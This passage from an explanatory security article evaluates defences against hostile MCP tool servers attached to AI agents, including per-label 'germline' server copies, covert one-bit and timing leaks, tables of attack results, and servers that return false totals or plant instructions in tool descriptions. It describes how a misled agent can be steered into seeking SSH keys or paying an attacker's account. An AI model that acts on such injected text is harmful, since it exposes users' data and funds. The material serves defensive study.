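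Only one copy of the server can reach ocr.example. Its memory starts with the server's code and no user data, and everything it receives afterwards is on the list. A program can compute only from what it has, so the request can't depend on the salary sheet, however the hidden code encodes or disguises its output.

Before any copy runs, the broker must use the labels and the server's declared destinations to decide which copies to create. Creating the ocr.example copy only when the copy with both documents tries to contact that service would take less computation, but it would let hostile code leak a secret one bit per call, by contacting ocr.example for a 1 and staying silent for a 0. In a test, the receiving service recovered all 64 bits of a secret in 64 calls under this on-demand design, and none when the broker chose the copies in advance.

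The guarantee also depends on the kernel and the broker working correctly and on the bookkeeper's labels being right. If she marks the salary sheet *finance* by mistake, ocr.example may receive it. File names and tool arguments go to every copy, so a file called `dismissal-of-J-Brandt.pdf` could reveal its subject to ocr.example even if the contents stayed secret.

The proof also doesn't cover timing. One copy can signal to another by varying its processor use in a pattern, and the researchers measured leaks of 38 to 48 bits a second when copies ran side by side. Running them one after another cut the rate to at most 0.61 bits a second, which is too slow to leak a salary sheet but perhaps not a short password.

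### Results from 51 attacks

To compare the method with other defences, the researchers wrote five MCP servers, for documents, databases, web pages, code checking and mail, and 52 signed updates with hidden hostile code. In each trial, every protected document contained a fresh random marker, and five receiving machines recorded everything that arrived. The researchers counted a leak whenever a marker reached a recipient that shouldn't have it, even if the server had disguised it with a common encoding.

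The updates gave 51 attack cases, because two of them worked as a pair. The researchers ran each case three times under each setup:

| Setup | Runs with a leak (of 153) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature and pinned publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, with labels on the server's replies | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, with a fresh process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
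| Germline copies, but one copy gets all of a call's documents | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

Limits on file access and network destinations stopped every attack that contacted an unlisted host or stole unrelated files. Servers that saved documents from earlier calls leaked in 6 of 15 runs both with and without the limits. An update whose only change was a malicious dependency also leaked every time.

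Starting a fresh process for every call stopped most of the remaining leaks. It failed against a pair of servers in which one left data for the other to send, and in some cases where one call included documents with different labels.

Every count in the table, both overall and for each type of attack, is a multiple of three. This suggests that each case gave the same result on all three tries, so the evidence amounts to 51 cases rather than 153 independent runs. The percentages also depend on which attacks the researchers chose to write. More attacks that sent stolen data to unlisted hosts would have made ordinary confinement look much better. The ranking of the setups is more informative than the size of the differences between them.

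The zero is better supported than the other figures because the proof explains it, but the proof covers the design and not every line of the prototype. The same team designed the defence, wrote the attacks and built the detector. The team plans to release the code with the conference version of the paper, and outside attackers may then find a gap between the design and the prototype.

Checks before installation missed many of the same 52 updates. A scan of the source code flagged only one after the researchers obscured the hostile code. A trial run with three calls and decoy data flagged 28, but missed updates that waited before acting or saved documents for a later call.

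### The 91 generated variants

The researchers also had a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, write hostile versions of a note-reading server that comes with MCPGuard-Dynamic. From 189 attempts, they kept 91 that gave the same output as the original server and leaked a marker when nothing blocked the leak.

| Where the variant sent data | Variants | Stopped by an egress allowlist | Stopped by germline execution |
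|---|---|---|---|
| A host on no allowlist | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| A host the rules permitted | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The allowlist therefore stopped 78% of the variants, but that share depends on how many variants of each type the researchers generated, so it doesn't estimate how well the allowlist would do against real attackers. An attacker who expects an allowlist will send the data to a permitted host if he can collect it there, while one who copies old malware may not.

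### Speed and existing servers

A call that needed one copy typically took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times as fast as starting a fresh process. The slowest of these calls summarised a PDF, and most of its added time went into parsing the file again in the new copy. Each further copy added about 56 milliseconds. A call with three copies took 97 milliseconds, only slightly less than the 103 milliseconds for a fresh process. In the researchers' harmless test session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy, but an office that mixes many labels in each request would need more.

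Delays of this size barely matter when a language model takes seconds to respond. The researchers had Qwen3-32B choose the tool calls in seven document tasks. A typical task took 2.04 seconds with germline execution and 1.81 to 1.97 seconds with the other setups. The model completed all seven, and no marker leaked.

Four official MCP servers ran under germline execution without changes to their code. Across 780 calls, their output matched that of the unprotected servers, except for the time reported by a clock tool. The git server needed one small exception to the file rules before it would start. The results are encouraging, but the prototype runs only Python servers on Linux.

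It also takes a lot of preparation. The host needs a list of the documents a call will use and their labels, and the server must declare its destinations. No platform covered so far collects such labels from its users. An office could start with one label per folder, which would be enough to stop files in the payroll folder from being sent to ocr.example.

Tracking everything a session has read takes less detailed planning but, as with FlowSh, can block unrelated requests. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested two systems that do this. Both blocked copying that would have leaked data, but they also refused a permitted copy to a private destination and, after the agent had read something sensitive, refused to send an unrelated note. Germline execution would allow the note, because the copy that sends it never held the sensitive document.

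### Evidence against a hostile server

The mismatches that the broker records can help expose a hostile release. After a mismatch, the broker reruns the release with the same clock, random seed and stored information, changing only the documents that the destination wasn't allowed to have. If the request changes too, the server was using those documents. In the 153 attack runs, the broker recorded 12 mismatches from four releases. The reruns confirmed that three of the releases were leaking and showed that the fourth's mismatch came from stored information.

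Fixing the clock and the random seed is necessary because harmless programs can also vary between runs. A harmless tool that read the time and drew a random number was falsely flagged in 20 of 20 runs without this precaution, and in none with it.

Since the evidence includes the exact hash of the release, a registry could repeat the test before withdrawing the release. But the registry would need the documents involved, and the bookkeeper can't reasonably send it the salary sheet. She could try to reproduce the mismatch with an invented sheet, but that would fail if the hidden code responds only to particular contents.

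Often there is no mismatch to investigate. When she asks for an invoice total, the broker creates only one copy and has nothing to compare it with. The leak fails, but she doesn't learn that the server is hostile and keeps using it.

### Remote servers and permitted data

The bookkeeper's host can't make copies of a remote server. The broker can control only which documents the server receives and what happens to its replies. It treats each reply as if it may contain anything the server was ever allowed to receive, so it limits where the model can forward the reply.

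Less cautious labels can fail to stop a leak. The researchers tested CaMeL, a system that labels each reply mainly by the tool and inputs used in the current call. A server received a private email in one call and repeated it in its reply to the next. CaMeL labelled the second reply public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked an attempt to send the email directly. This failure occurs only if the person who set up CaMeL has declared the server free of side effects, which is an easy mistake to make about a trusted server.

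However, the cautious labels also blocked legitimate posts. One honest remote server in the tests handled both private and public data. The agent completed two of three public posts based on that server's replies with ordinary labels, but none with the cautious ones. Users who rely on remote servers for public work would soon be tempted to loosen the labels.

Germline execution also doesn't prevent misuse of data that a destination is allowed to receive. It treats a web host as one destination, whatever the account or path, so hidden code could still upload the invoice to a thief's account at ocr.example. It probably wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp` either, since Postmark has to receive every email it delivers. Stopping either theft requires a proxy that can read the requests.

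A harmful command that contains no secrets, such as an instruction to delete a mailbox, is outside the method's scope too.

### When the answer itself is false

A server can do harm without sending data anywhere, because the model acts on the text it returns. The hijacked invoice server could give a false total for the printer's invoice, or give the right total and present the attacker's bank account as the printer's new one. A sandbox allows both answers, because the server has to return text to work.

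Misleading text can also arrive before the first call, in a tool's description or input schema. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) points out that such text influences which tools the model chooses and what inputs it gives them. A server can therefore influence a model that never calls it. In a long task, the model may carry a false statement from one server into its calls to others.

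Sandboxes around the other servers limit what a misled model can do with them. If text from the invoice server leads the model to look for the bookkeeper's SSH keys, a file server confined to the invoice folder can't supply them, though the model can still get them if it has an unrestricted command line. A sandboxed payment server will still pay the attacker's account if the model tells it to, because the payment only requires contacting the bank, which its rules allow. The hostile time server in the AgentBound tests relied on this.

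Rostamzadeh and colleagues reviewed published attacks and asked which part of the system could stop each one earliest. They argue that the host is particularly well placed to stop attacks, because it has access to the tool descriptions and the model's intended action, and can refuse a call before it takes effect. They found that existing defences concentrate on the tools themselves and leave gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain. They didn't measure how well the host's checks would work.

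Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes the company's toolkit, AGT, which scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions and lookalike names before the model reads them. It also applies fixed rules before every call and inspects each reply before passing it on. Microsoft says the toolkit governs the agent's actions and doesn't filter what the model writes. Inspecting replies may catch an instruction to make a payment, but it is unlikely to catch a wrong total, which looks like any other number.

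Some attacks may fail against a more careful model. One of the hostile servers in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* hid earlier data in its reply and relied on the agent to forward it. This worked with Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, but not with Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on. The model and the setting both changed, so it is unclear which made the difference. The server that added saved documents to its own requests leaked with both models under ordinary confinement, because it didn't rely on the model to forward the data.

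For payments, the bookkeeper is better off with a rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The host can allow payments only to accounts already on her supplier list, and require her to confirm any new account with the supplier by telephone. That would stop the change of bank account. To catch the wrong total, she still has to compare it with the PDF.
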